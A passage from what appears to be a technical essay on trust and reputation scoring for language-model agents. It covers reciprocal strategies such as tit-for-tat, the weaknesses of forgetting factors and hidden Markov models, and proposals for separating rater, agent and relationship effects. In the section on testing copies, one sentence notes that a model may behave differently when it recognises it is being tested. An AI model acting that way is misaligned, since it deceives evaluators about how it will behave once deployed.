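| All outcomes count equally | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
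| Window of the last 10 outcomes | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The agent's rule and both raters' conduct are the same in every column, and only the order of the rounds differs. Someone who watched the discounted score fall from 0.91 after A's rounds to 0.19 after B's would conclude that the agent had become untrustworthy, but it would still cooperate with A if A returned for another round.

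These methods fail here because they treat a difference between partners as a change over time. A recent outcome is a better guide than an old one if the agent's conduct has changed in the meantime. But here A's own outcomes from 20 rounds ago perfectly predict how the agent will treat A next, while B's outcome from the last round doesn't help predict it at all.

### When forgetting does work

Forgetting works well when an agent's conduct changes in the same way toward everyone. Suppose an agent cooperates with both raters for 20 rounds, then defects against both for the next 20 because its notes have deteriorated. The ordinary beta score is 0.50, but a forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers it to 0.17, which is much closer to what either rater should now expect.

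The discounted score is 0.17 for this agent and 0.19 for the tit-for-tat agent after B's rounds. The scores are almost the same, even though an honest newcomer should avoid the agent that has drifted and can safely deal with the tit-for-tat agent.

*Distributed Online Life-Long Learning (DOL3) for Multi-agent Trust and Reputation Assessment* (Ramamoorthy, Gupta and Sundaram, 2024) presents a system designed for the case that suits these methods, where each seller gives good service with a probability p(t) that can change at any time but does not depend on the buyer. Observers of the market estimate each seller's quality, share their estimates, and regularly erase what they have learned so that old impressions don't distort new estimates. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that the method beat older trust models in 90% of cases in simulations with volatile sellers.

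Even when all partners see the same change, it is hard to know how quickly to discount old outcomes. Lygizou and Kalles point out that agents change at different speeds and times, so no fixed rate suits them all. One proposal sets the forgetting factor r to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of outcomes over which the agent's behaviour stays constant, but ElSalamouny and colleagues note that nobody has said how to estimate m. A forgetting factor also limits how certain a score can become. With r = 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10, so a record of 1,000 outcomes counts for no more than ten fresh ones.

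ElSalamouny and colleagues also calculated the error for an agent that moves between four states, with a 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% chance of success. If the agent was more likely to change state than to stay in it, it was best not to forget at all. Forgetting helped only when changes were fairly rare, and then the result depended heavily on the choice of r.

### Hidden Markov models

A more sophisticated remedy is to model the changes in the agent's behaviour. *HMM-based Trust Model*, by ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an agent is always in one of a few states, each with its own probability of good conduct, and moves between them at random with fixed probabilities. Raters see the outcomes but not the states. The standard Baum–Welch algorithm adjusts all these probabilities to make the recorded sequence of outcomes more likely, but it can stop at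 a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

To predict the next outcome, the model first works out how probable each state is, given the record. It then allows for a move to another state:

P(good next) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x | record) · A(x, y) · g(y),

where A(x, y) is the probability of moving from state x to state y, and g(y) is the probability of good conduct in state y. With only one state, this reduces to the biased coin behind the beta score.

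In one of the paper's examples, the agent behaves well 95% of the time in its good state and 5% of the time in its bad state. It leaves the good state with probability 0.10 and the bad state with probability 0.12. After a long run of bad outcomes, the agent is almost certainly in its bad state, and the probability that it will be in the good state next time is about 0.126. The predicted chance of good conduct is then

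0.126 × 0.95 + 0.874 × 0.05 = 0.16.

After a long run of good outcomes, it is 0.86.

This model would fit the tit-for-tat agent's record fairly well if A and B each played in long runs. It would find a good state for A's rounds and a bad state for B's. But these states describe which rater is present, not a condition of the agent, and the transition probabilities describe how often the raters switch. If A returns after B's 20 rounds, the model predicts cooperation with a probability of 0.16, but the agent will certainly cooperate. The model would be right most of the time only because the next partner is usually the same as the last one.

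If a coin toss decides which rater plays each round, even that advantage disappears. Apart from B's first round, the outcomes look like fair coin tosses. ElSalamouny and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an agent's four states were equally likely to come next, whatever its current state. The ordinary beta score, with no forgetting, then had no error that could be removed. That score is the best possible prediction for someone who sees only outcomes, but anyone who knows that A is next can predict the agent's move exactly.

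Hidden Markov models have advantages over forgetting in the cases they were built for. ElSalamouny and colleagues fitted two-state models to simulated four-state agents, using records of 300 outcomes. The hidden Markov model predicted better than the beta score when the agents changed state often. When changes were rare, the beta score with the best forgetting factor was slightly better, but raters cannot reliably find that factor from the outcomes alone.

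Fitting a separate hidden Markov model to each rater's record would solve part of the problem, because A's record would no longer contain B's outcomes. But the model fitted to B's record would still go wrong if B changed its own behaviour. Suppose B starts to cooperate in round 21. The agent, which copies B's previous move, defects once more and then cooperates from round 22 on. The model would represent this as a random switch to the good state, unrelated to B's behaviour. B could not learn from the model that cooperating caused the change, or that defecting again would reverse it.

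The difficulty comes from the mathematical assumption that the next outcome depends only on the agent's current state. *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* similarly criticises most trust models of this kind for using the outcomes of past interactions while ignoring their context. The problem of pooling returns when reports from several raters are combined. *An HMM-based reputation model* describes a way to mix these reports into one approximate model of an agent's behaviour, but this assumes that the agent has one pattern of behaviour.

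### Different rules with the same record

Keeping each rater's record separate makes A's score of 0.95 an accurate prediction as long as A keeps cooperating. But the score doesn't show what the agent would do if A defected, because an agent that always cooperates would leave the same record with A, as would several other kinds of agent.

The table shows the scores that four response rules would earn over 20 rounds with A, B and a third rater, C, who cooperates in every round except the tenth. Grim trigger defects in every round after a rater's first defection, and win-stay-lose-shift changes its move only after a low payoff.

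| Response rule | A always cooperates | B always defects | C defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Grim trigger | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A's record is the same for all four rules, and playing 1,000 rounds instead of 20 raises every score to 0.999 without distinguishing them. B's record doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because B never cooperates. C's single defection separates those two, but it makes grim trigger look like win-stay-lose-shift, which keeps defecting against C because C doesn't punish it.

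These differences matter to an honest supplier. Suppose it has shipped 50 full orders to a purchasing agent that has always paid on time, and then a warehouse error leaves one order short. Depending on its rule, the agent might ignore the mistake, pay late once, or pay late from then on. The 50 prompt payments are equally consistent with all three responses.

The problem is worst when an agent's partners are well behaved, because they rarely give it a reason to do anything but cooperate. Harsh or careless partners produce more varied evidence of how it behaves, but lower scores. A reputation system that rewards high scores may therefore favour agents that have never had a difficult partner over agents that have handled one reasonably.

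Language models may not follow any of these rules exactly, and their choices are partly random. This makes it harder to tell the rules apart using a short record, because one unexpected defection could be noise or the start of a grudge.

### What raters stop seeing

Raters also stop rating an agent once they give up on it, so later ratings come only from those who still trust it. A rater who left too early never finds out that giving up was a mistake.

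Even a stationary agent can suffer from this. Suppose it behaves well 80% of the time, and each rater keeps dealing with it as long as the rater's own beta score for it is at least 0.5. A rater leaves once the bad outcomes outnumber the good ones. The chance that this ever happens is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so a quarter of the raters will abandon a fairly good agent, and their scores for it will stay between 0.33 and 0.5 permanently. A rater whose score is too high keeps dealing with the agent and corrects the score, so the errors that remain are all scores that are too low. This differs from a self-fulfilling score because the agent's conduct doesn't get worse. The raters just stop observing it.

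When an agent reciprocates, the raters who leave may be the ones who would gain most by staying and changing their own behaviour. B's score of 0.09 for the tit-for-tat agent would be a good reason to avoid it if the score described a fixed tendency, but one cooperative move by B would restore cooperation. With the usual payoffs, B would earn 0 instead of 1 in the round when it cooperates alone, then 3 instead of 1 in every round of mutual cooperation. If the agent plays grim trigger, B loses 1 and gains nothing. The agent's record doesn't show which strategy the agent uses, and it never will if B leaves.

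Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) show in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* how much the choice of partners affects the evidence behind reputation scores. They simulated agents that called on each other for answers and rated the results. Some were persistent liars, which always gave wrong answers. They tried three ways of choosing whom to call on and measured how well the scores identified the liars using F1, which is 1 if the system flags every liar and no other agent, and 0 if it catches no liars.

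| How agents choose whom to ask | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to the score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence behind it | 0.07 |

The strict filter protects its users from agents with bad scores, but it also prevents interactions that would provide more evidence about those agents. Choosing agents at random identifies the liars, but it also sends them work. Agents at risk of losing money have good reason to prefer the filter, even though the group learns less.

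Letting old ratings expire gives an agent another chance, but expiry isn't evidence of improvement. Chard and colleagues also simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Once the system had identified such an agent, other agents mostly stopped calling on it, its bad ratings faded, and they began to use it again. It gave more wrong answers and was flagged again. An agent that had reformed would have come back into use in the same way.

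### What newer systems compute

Recent proposals for language-model agents mostly keep the beta score and add to it. Chard and colleagues' system, Cairn, lets agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and submit a rating afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1 and a weight for the strength of the evidence. The effect of a rating halves every three days. Let α be 1 plus the total remaining weight of good conduct, and β the same for bad conduct. Cairn then calculates

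μ = α / (α + β), c = n / (n + 3), and composite = cμ + (1 − c)/2,

where n = α + β − 2 is the amount of evidence that remains and c is a measure of confidence. The composite score stays near 0.5 when there is little evidence, so a single bad rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458. Cairn returns c along with the score, so users can distinguish an unrated agent from an average one.

These are sensible improvements, but they don't solve the two-rater problem. If A and B submit their 20 ratings at about the same time, the tit-for-tat agent's composite score is 0.52. If B submits three days after A, the score is 0.39, and if A submits three days after B, it is 0.66. The confidence value c is above 0.9 in all three cases because it measures the amount of evidence, not whether the raters agree.

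If B's ratings are the only ones, they give the agent a composite score of 0.14. As they expire, the score rises, reaching 0.45 after 12 days without a new rating, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. It approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so anyone who requires a score of at least 0.5 will not try the agent again until somebody else has rated it well.

In simulation, Cairn's scores were accurate for agents that answered correctly with a fixed probability, differing from the true rate by only 0.017 on average. The simulation also included one kind of agent that treated partners differently. These colluders answered correctly only for members of their own group and gave everyone else the lowest rating. When partners were chosen at random, Cairn detected colluders as long as they were a minority. But their favouritism was fixed in advance, and no agent in the simulation changed its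 answers because of how a partner had treated it.

A Cairn rating can include a description of the task, a written rationale, a list of failures and scores for qualities such as accuracy, speed, cost and safety, but it has no field for how the rater behaved. A rater could describe its own behaviour in the rationale, but the composite score wouldn't use it. A small language model often writes the rating from the request and part of the result, which may contain some evidence of the rater's conduct that is then lost.

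An outside judge solves only part of the problem. In a field test, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The judge had no dealings with the agents, so its behaviour couldn't have provoked theirs. But an agent answering an insult could still have received a worse rating than one answering a polite question.

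In RAPS, the system presented in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents work on a problem together, and each keeps its own ratings of the others instead of sharing a single score. An agent has one rating of a colleague from direct experience, one for how far it trusts that colleague's reports about others, and one that combines direct experience with other agents' reports. All three are beta distributions that discount older evidence. A and B would each have an accurate direct rating of the tit-for-tat agent, but neither would have a record of why their ratings differ.

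The method worked well against agents instructed to mislead the group. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a group with two honest agents and three adversarial ones answered 83.0% correctly with the reputation system and 33.3% without it. The adversaries tried to mislead everybody, so any honest witness's report was useful to the others. The experiment didn't include agents that treat each colleague according to how that colleague has behaved.

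RAPS could misjudge witnesses in that situation. Before an agent accepts a report, it compares the report with its own estimate and divides the difference by their combined standard deviation. With undiscounted counts, A's and B's ratings of the tit-for-tat agent are about 12 standard deviations apart. A would therefore count B's truthful report as evidence that B is an unreliable witness, and might then disregard what B says about other agents. Rejecting B's report does keep A's own estimate accurate, but that is because the tit-for-tat agent treats A and B differently. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' observers also give less weight to neighbours who disagree with them about a seller.

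A newcomer would make the opposite mistake. Its initial estimate is so uncertain that A's and B's reports both lie within 1.6 standard deviations of it. With a threshold of 2 standard deviations, it would accept both reports and arrive at a score close to 0.5.

RAPS stores only the weights of good and bad outcomes in these ratings, with no record of the rater's own conduct. However, the language model that judges each contribution also reads the rater's history, so it could in principle excuse a colleague's poor answer because the rater had given the colleague bad information. Nobody who later received the rating would know whether the model had made that allowance.

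A third proposal, *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calculates reputation from how often an agent completes its tasks, how promptly it completes them, what resources it contributes and whether its records are consistent. The system combines these into a weighted score, updates it with Bayes' rule and discounts older evidence. Agents also rate each other, and the system penalises those it catches giving dishonest ratings, but this doesn't help with B because B's ratings are honest.

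This system's listed measures also leave out the rater's conduct, though its records might contain the data needed to measure it. Each agent must sign and submit its prompts, responses, tool calls and task results, and the regulator keeps them in a database for settling disputes. If two agents disagree about a failed task, the regulator can look up what each did. The reputation score doesn't use the records that way. The experiments tested how well the system detected attacks and how quickly it processed records, but not whether the reputation scores predicted how agents would treat their next partner.

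## What should a trust model estimate instead of a single score?

A log that shows what both sides did in each dealing can be used to estimate how an agent will treat a partner who behaves in a particular way. A supplier thinking of selling gloves to the purchasing agent knows how it plans to behave, so it wants an estimate of how the agent will respond to that behaviour. Researchers developed most of the available methods for people or for simpler programs. No one appears to have compared these methods on language-model agents with long memories, so the case for using them there is partly inference.

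### Estimating the response rule

The most direct approach is to estimate the agent's response rule:

P(good conduct | partner's recent conduct, memory state).

If an agent remembers only the previous round, its rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each kind of round. A rater can estimate them by counting how often the agent cooperated after each kind. Han and colleagues estimated these probabilities for whole models, and Tewolde and colleagues broke down their models' choices by the partner's previous action in four games. Both pooled many games, so a rater who wants the rule of one particular agent has to collect evidence from that agent.

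Knowing a probability p to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

observations. That is 96 if p is 0.5 and about 35 if p is 0.1 or 0.9, but a rater who doesn't know p has to plan for 96. Four probabilities then take at least 384 observations, and more if some situations are rare.

Some combinations of the two parties' actions are very rare in ordinary trade. The agent from the earlier examples has cooperation probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. If its supplier ships 95% of orders in full and the rest short at random, the agent pays on time in 77% of cases. A short order and a late payment then coincide in about 1.2% of orders (0.05 × 0.23). Collecting 96 such cases would take about 8,300 orders, or 33 years at one order per working day.

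A longer memory multiplies the number of situations. Two remembered rounds can go 16 ways, which take at least 1,536 observations to cover, and three can go 64 ways. A record of 80 orders could go too many ways for anyone to cover them all.

A formula with a few adjustable numbers needs less data. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, describe how one party responds to another as

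response = T × ρ × tanh(κx).

Here x is the partner's average cooperation over the last few periods, compared with a baseline. T is how much the party trusts this partner, ρ is how sensitive it is to the partner's conduct, and κ sets how steeply the response rises. The tanh function levels off, so even terrible conduct gets a limited response. A rater would need to estimate only these few numbers, however many periods the average covers.

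Pant and Yu simulated 15,625 combinations of settings and compared the model with the history of Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024, where it earned 43 of 51 points on their own scoring scheme. They did not test it on language models, and some language models would not fit it. An average ignores the order of events, so it can't represent an agent that never forgives a first betrayal. The formula also doesn't allow for the last round, when Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in Affonso's games.

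A rater can also manage with less data by assuming that the agent follows one of a short list of rules. Suppose it plays either tit-for-tat or grim trigger and makes the wrong move 5% of the time. A supplier ships short once and then ships a full order. Tit-for-tat pays the next bill on time with probability 0.95 and grim trigger with probability 0.05, so one prompt payment multiplies the odds of tit-for-tat over grim trigger by 19. Han and colleagues classified ten-round games in this way. Sometimes several standard rules fitted the same game, and sometimes none did, in which case a neural network chose the label. The method is quick but can be badly wrong if the agent's real rule isn't on the list.

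### Borrowing evidence from agents on the same model

Many agents run on the same language model, so a rater rarely has to start from nothing. Before anyone has dealt with a new agent, evidence about others on the same model can supply a prior, an initial estimate of how the new agent will behave.

Some trust models already share evidence between agents. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes two hierarchical Bayesian models, BLADE and HABIT. In both, one layer models each agent, and a layer above it models the population the agents come from. In HABIT, the upper layer also models how informative each source of reputation is. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) uses the same idea more crudely, basing trust on stereotypes. Treating all agents that run on the same language model as a population is a natural extension, but it is untested.

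The value of such a prior depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose that agents on a certain model cooperate after a betrayal with an average probability μ, and that the standard deviation between agents is τ. If a beta distribution describes them, knowing this is worth

m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

observations of the new agent. With μ at 0.2, the prior is worth 99 observations if τ is 0.04, 24 if τ is 0.08, and only 3 if τ is 0.2. When agents on the same model are nearly alike, the rater may need no new evidence to get within 0.1.

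In the middle case, the rater starts with 24 imaginary outcomes, 4.8 of them good. If the new agent then cooperates after 3 of 6 betrayals, its estimated chance of cooperating after a betrayal is 7.8/30, or 0.26. The ordinary beta score would be 0.5, based on only six observations.

The same prior misleads if the new agent doesn't belong to the population. Suppose its owner has told it to overlook suppliers' mistakes, and it cooperates after 80% of betrayals. Even after 24 betrayals, with cooperation following about 19 of them, the estimated rate is only 0.50, because the prior carries as much weight as 24 observations.

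Several results suggest that such mismatches are common. Han and colleagues analysed average cooperation across 300 combinations of model, language and payoff size. The model alone accounted for 44.8% of the variation. Differences in how models responded to the prompt's language accounted for another 18.0%, and differences in how they responded to payoff size for 19.1%. A prior based on small-stakes games in English could therefore be wrong for an agent that negotiates large contracts in another language. Instructions can also affect behaviour, as Qwen3 235B's odd response to being called selfish shows.

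Belonging to the same model family is even weaker evidence. In Affonso's cooperation games, the four larger Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, but the two cheaper Haiku models did so only about 40% of the time. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found systematic differences even between models and altered variants with the same starting weights. A rater should therefore define the population by exact model, language, type of instructions and memory length, although this leaves fewer agents for estimating the prior.

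### Separating the agent from its raters

Psychologists have a related problem when people rate each other. How far Sandy trusts Mark depends on how trusting she is in general, on how far other people trust him, and on something particular to the two of them. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, uses this example to explain the social relations model, which he and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s. Applied to trust scores, it gives

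rating = mean + agent effect + rater effect + relationship effect.

The agent effect is how far an agent's ratings are above or below average across all raters. The rater effect is how far a rater's ratings are above or below average across all agents. Whatever remains is specific to that pair of rater and agent. In this invented example, each rating is the percentage of dealings that the rater reported as good.

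| | Rater K | Rater L | Rater M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Agent Y | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Agent Z | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 40 | 60 |

The overall mean is 60. The agent effects are 0 for X, +10 for Y and −10 for Z, and the rater effects are +10 for K, +10 for L and −20 for M. M's expected rating of X is therefore 60 + 0 − 20, or 40. The actual rating is 30, so the relationship effect is −10. K's rating of X is 10 points higher than expected. M did better with Z than with X, even though X has the higher average.

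Agent Y has no relationship effects, so its ratings differ only because the raters differ. A newcomer can therefore adjust Y's average for the kind of rater it expects to be, but X's average is a poorer guide. In an extended version of the model, Kenny and Goldring use "volatility" to mean greater relationship variance for some of the people being rated than for others. Reporting an agent's volatility beside its score would warn users when the score depends heavily on who they are. This use is an inference from research on people.

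An apparent relationship effect can also be luck. If each rating in the table summarises 20 dealings, chance would typically move a rating near 50 by about 11 points either way, so M's −10 with X could easily be chance. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, say that separating relationship from error takes at least two observations of each pair. A trust model could split an agent's history into two periods and check whether the same pairs stand out in both.

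Having few raters is another source of error, because it makes individuals look more different than they are. In *Mathematics of the SRM*, Kenny gives an example with six people in which the variance of the estimated individual effects is 1.77. The same data would give 1.89 if each person had been in a group of five and 2.11 in a group of four, while the corrected figure for an unlimited number of partners is 1.31. Researchers mostly use the model to estimate how much each component matters in general, and using it to score a particular agent places greater demands on the data.

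Kenny (2021) reports that, among people, relationship effects account for 42% of the variance in ratings of personality traits and 57% in ratings of liking. These effects tend to be less stable than a person's general reputation. When people met on four days in a row, relationship effects correlated at 0.76 from one day to the next, while target effects, the equivalent of agent effects, correlated at 0.98.

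Language models may show such partner-specific effects in some settings but not others. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared agents and people in a reference game, where partners have to agree on what they are describing. Pairs of people reused each other's words in about 10% of turns in the first few rounds and more than 30% by round 30, while artificial pairs, made up of people who had not talked to each other, stayed near zero. The language models' overlap was between 95% and 100% in both real and artificial pairs, which left little room for a difference between them. Sharing vocabulary is also very different from cooperating, where Affonso's models clearly treated different partners differently.

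### Harsh judges and harsh partners

M's ratings average 30 points below those of K and L. M may be a strict judge who gives low ratings for conduct that K and L would accept. Or M may ship short, so that agents really do pay it late. A newcomer should correct for M's strictness in the first case, but in the second it should treat M's ratings as an accurate forecast of how agents treat suppliers that ship short.

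The table looks the same whether M is a harsh partner or a harsh judge, so the only way to tell is to record what M did. Suppose the delivery records show that M ships half its orders short. If M gives good ratings after 70% of its full orders and 10% of its short ones, its average is 40%, and it rates full orders just as K and L rate theirs. M is then a harsh partner. If M gives good ratings after 40% of each kind of order, it is probably a harsh judge.

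Comparing M's short orders with its full ones matters here. If M always shipped short and the other suppliers never did, nobody could tell whether its ratings reflected its shipping or its standards. Even M's own orders can mislead, since an agent with a memory may pay late for a full order because last month's was short. The record should therefore cover M's recent conduct as well as the order being rated. It should also come from delivery scans or the agent's logs where possible, since a supplier that ships short has a reason not to report it.

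The standard statistics can accommodate this. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model*, give a version for yes-or-no outcomes. With a measure of conduct added, it becomes

y\* = βx + a + b + e,

and the model predicts a good rating when y\* is zero or more. Here x is the rater's recent conduct toward the agent, with the overall mean absorbed into the βx term. The letters a, b and e stand for the rater, agent and relationship effects. The coefficient β measures how far ratings depend on what the rater did, and a then measures how strict or lenient the rater is, given its conduct. Koster and colleagues' own example was a company where 33 employees named the colleagues they went to for advice, and x recorded friendships and who reported to whom. The relationship component made up about 43% of the variance there. *Dyadic Reciprocity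 as a Function of Covariates* (2020) goes a step further by letting the strength of reciprocity itself depend on a recorded variable.

In this research, most people both give and receive ratings. In a market where only suppliers give ratings and only agents receive them, the table's calculation is still possible, but Koster and colleagues note that generalized reciprocity, the tendency of those who give more to receive more, can't be estimated. Their models also assume that the effects stay constant over time. The agent's response to a change in M's conduct can be estimated only if x varies enough.

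No one appears to have used the method for trust scores of language-model agents. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites it only as a reason to study how an agent communicates with a particular partner.

### Testing a copy

An agent's operator can test a copy of the agent, which isn't possible with a person. The operator copies the exact model, instructions and memory state, and connects the copy's tools to dummy accounts. Scripted partners interact with the copy, and the operator then deletes it. The working agent has no memory of the test, so the test can't provoke it or teach it anything.

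Scripted suppliers can be chosen to reveal different parts of the purchasing agent's response rule:

| Scripted supplier | What the copy's payments reveal |
|---|---|
| Always ships in full | Whether the agent pays promptly when unprovoked |
| Ships short once, then in full | How quickly it forgives |
| Always ships short | Whether it protects the clinics' money |
| Ships thirty small orders in full, then a large one short | Whether good conduct can talk it out of checking |
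| A stranger, after another supplier has cheated | Whether it punishes the wrong supplier |

Copies also let the tester study rare situations without waiting for them to occur. The tester can write a history that ends with a short order and a late payment, give it to 96 copies and record one decision from each. Covering all four situations takes 384 decisions instead of thousands of orders. Because the copies don't share what happens to them, their decisions are independent draws from one memory state. But the result holds only for that state and that history. An invented history may also contain late payments that this agent would never have made.

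Parts of this method have been tried on language models that carry no memory from earlier work. Affonso used scripted opponents. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used random opponents with a range of cooperation rates, which show how an agent responds to partners who cooperate only some of the time. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 games with scripted partners and found the best response to each kind by checking every possible sequence of the model's ten moves. This gives a standard for judging the model's play.

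Asking an agent what it would do can't replace testing it. Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of two strategies would have the higher average payoff, using separate calls whose answers never entered the game. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing about the same amount.

### Does a test predict the working agent?

Testing a copy with an empty memory can be a poor way to predict how an agent that has worked for months will behave. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma games, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated far less when it could see ten past rounds instead of one. The copy should therefore have the working agent's memory. That memory may include customers' private data, which is a good reason for the operator or an auditor to run the test rather than a supplier.

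The length of the test also matters. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2, a model since replaced, was defecting steadily after 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting when it was given only the last ten rounds, but when it was given the whole game it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. A twenty-round test would have missed the reversal. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 showed no such sensitivity to memory, so a tester can't know in advance how long the test needs to be.

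Wording can change the result too. When Huynh and colleagues replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones, most models still contributed even with no risk to avoid. But most of them contributed less when the prompt stated that only the player's own cash mattered. A test prompt should therefore repeat the working agent's instructions about its goals. Affonso planned to vary cover stories and goals but did not do so at scale, so we don't know how well his results hold outside the original prompts. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as some of the writing in Free Systems' study suggested.

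There is some evidence that economic games predict how models behave in realistic work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open models play six such games. Teams of agents running on the same models then analysed data and wrote scientific reports while sharing a limited budget. In one game, everyone's payoff depended on the player who made the least effort, and models that made more effort in that game later produced more accurate reports. This link held after the researchers controlled for general ability. The games typically ran 67 times faster than the team tasks.

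This supports using games to choose between models. It doesn't show that testing an agent will predict how it treats a partner after another hundred dealings, because Kumar and colleagues compared models and did not follow individual agents as their memories grew. An operator could check this by testing copies of many agents and comparing the results with how the originals treat real partners over the next month.

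### Weighting witnesses by their conduct

A supplier that can't test a copy may still have access to other suppliers' reports. It could give more weight to the reports of those that behave as it does. Suppose the newcomer expects to cooperate at a rate c and a witness has cooperated at a rate w. A simple weight for that witness's report is

1 − |c − w|.

This method gives each newcomer a different score for the tit-for-tat agent, which had a pooled score of 0.52 from one rater who always cooperated and one who never did. For a newcomer who plans to cooperate 95% of the time, the cooperative rater's 20 good outcomes get a weight of 0.95, and the other rater's 1 good and 19 bad outcomes get a weight of 0.05. The score is then 20.05/22, or 0.91. For a newcomer who plans to cooperate only 5% of the time, it is 2.95/22, or 0.13. The agent would cooperate with them about 95% and 5% of the time,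 so both get a useful forecast from the same reports. A supplier can also try different values of c to see how the agent would respond if the supplier behaved better.

This weighting is an inference from the experiments on reciprocity, and no one appears to have tested it on language-model agents. Existing models usually weight witnesses by accuracy instead. Wang and colleagues compare each witness's past reports with what the buyer later experienced, and penalise a confident mistake more than a tentative one. If a provider turns out to be good, a witness who reported 100 bad outcomes and no good ones loses far more credibility than one who reported a single bad outcome.

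If an agent reciprocates, witnesses who behave like the newcomer will tend to give it accurate reports, so weighting witnesses by accuracy may find them without any record of how they behaved. But this takes time, because the newcomer has to act on a witness's reports before it can check them. Like RAPS, weighting by accuracy may also discount honest reports from harsh partners, although another harsh partner would find them very accurate. And if the newcomer changes how it behaves, the weights it has learned are out of date.

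Average conduct can be too coarse a measure of similarity. Two witnesses might each cooperate in half of 20 rounds with an agent that plays grim trigger. If one alternates, starting with cooperation, the agent cooperates with it twice. If the other cooperates for ten rounds and then defects for ten, the agent cooperates with it 11 times. Both witnesses get the same weight, but a newcomer would learn very different things from them. Comparing how often each witness defected first would help, if someone recorded the sequence of moves.

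### Separate records for different kinds of work

Reputation systems for AI agents have begun to record more of the circumstances behind each rating. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate reputation card for each type of task, with more weight on recent and well-checked results. Each entry records the agent, the task, how the work was checked, the outcome, the strength of the check and the time. An integrity field covers later disputes and penalties.

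In the paper's example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with the audits confirmed by expert reviewers. A single score would favour the first agent for auditing a financial program that handles $10 million. With a separate card for each type of task, the first agent's debugging record doesn't count towards the audit, so the second agent is chosen.

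*AgentReputation* proposes a design but reports no experiments, so nobody knows how much better its choices would be. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure the strength of a check and how to treat agents that have no record. Their entries also have no field for what the partner did. A purchasing agent would get one card for paying invoices, and late payments to honest suppliers would look the same on it as late payments to cheating ones.

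Adding the partner's recent conduct to each entry would fix that, and the idea of ranking evidence by strength would transfer well. For example, a delivery scan is stronger evidence of a full order than the supplier's own statement. But finer categories hold less data. Three kinds of work, two strengths of check and four situations make 24 categories, which would require 2,304 observations at 96 each. A hierarchical model could let similar categories share evidence, but it might also share evidence between categories that differ. Each entry would also need to identify the version of the agent it describes.

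### Choosing a method

A supplier with few interactions depends mostly on evidence from others. Its first five orders will hardly move a prior worth 24 outcomes, so it does better to check that the prior comes from agents with the same model, similar instructions and a similar length of memory. Reports from suppliers that behave as it does can then correct the prior. The estimate will still be rough, but a small first order limits what a mistake can cost.

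A marketplace with many thousands of dealings has enough data to separate the effects of agents, raters and relationships while accounting for the raters' conduct. For agents whose ratings hardly vary between partners, an ordinary score adjusted for the rater is enough. Estimating a response rule, which describes how an agent reacts to its partners' conduct, takes a lot of data, so the marketplace can reserve it for agents whose ratings vary widely between partners. It should refit the estimates regularly, because the agents' memories and their partners' conduct keep changing.

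When a single failure would be very damaging, it is worth testing copies of the agent rather than waiting for evidence from real failures. The test should include the decision that matters, such as an order a hundred times the usual size or the last one in a contract, because an agent that behaves well in small, repeated dealings may not do so there. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. This result applies only to the memory state the operator copied, so the trials need repeating if the agent has learned much before the real order.

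## What should a rating attach to when an agent's memory can be edited, copied or erased?

Suppose the purchasing agent has paid on time for all of its first 40 orders, so its beta score is 41/42, or 0.98. Its operator, the company that runs it, then makes three copies. One copy goes to clinics in the north, where suppliers ship full boxes, and another to clinics in the south, where suppliers often ship short. Both have the original's model, instructions and notes. The operator erases the third copy's memory before putting it to work. It isn't obvious which of the three should inherit the score.

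On the day of copying, the northern and southern copies would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the 40 orders are equally good evidence about both. That soon changes. Suppose that over the next 40 orders the northern copy always pays on time, while the southern copy withholds money from suppliers that ship short and pays on time only 4 times. Their scores then depend on how the market keeps its records:

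| Record-keeping | Northern copy | Southern copy |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy inherits the 40 orders | 0.99 | 0.55 |
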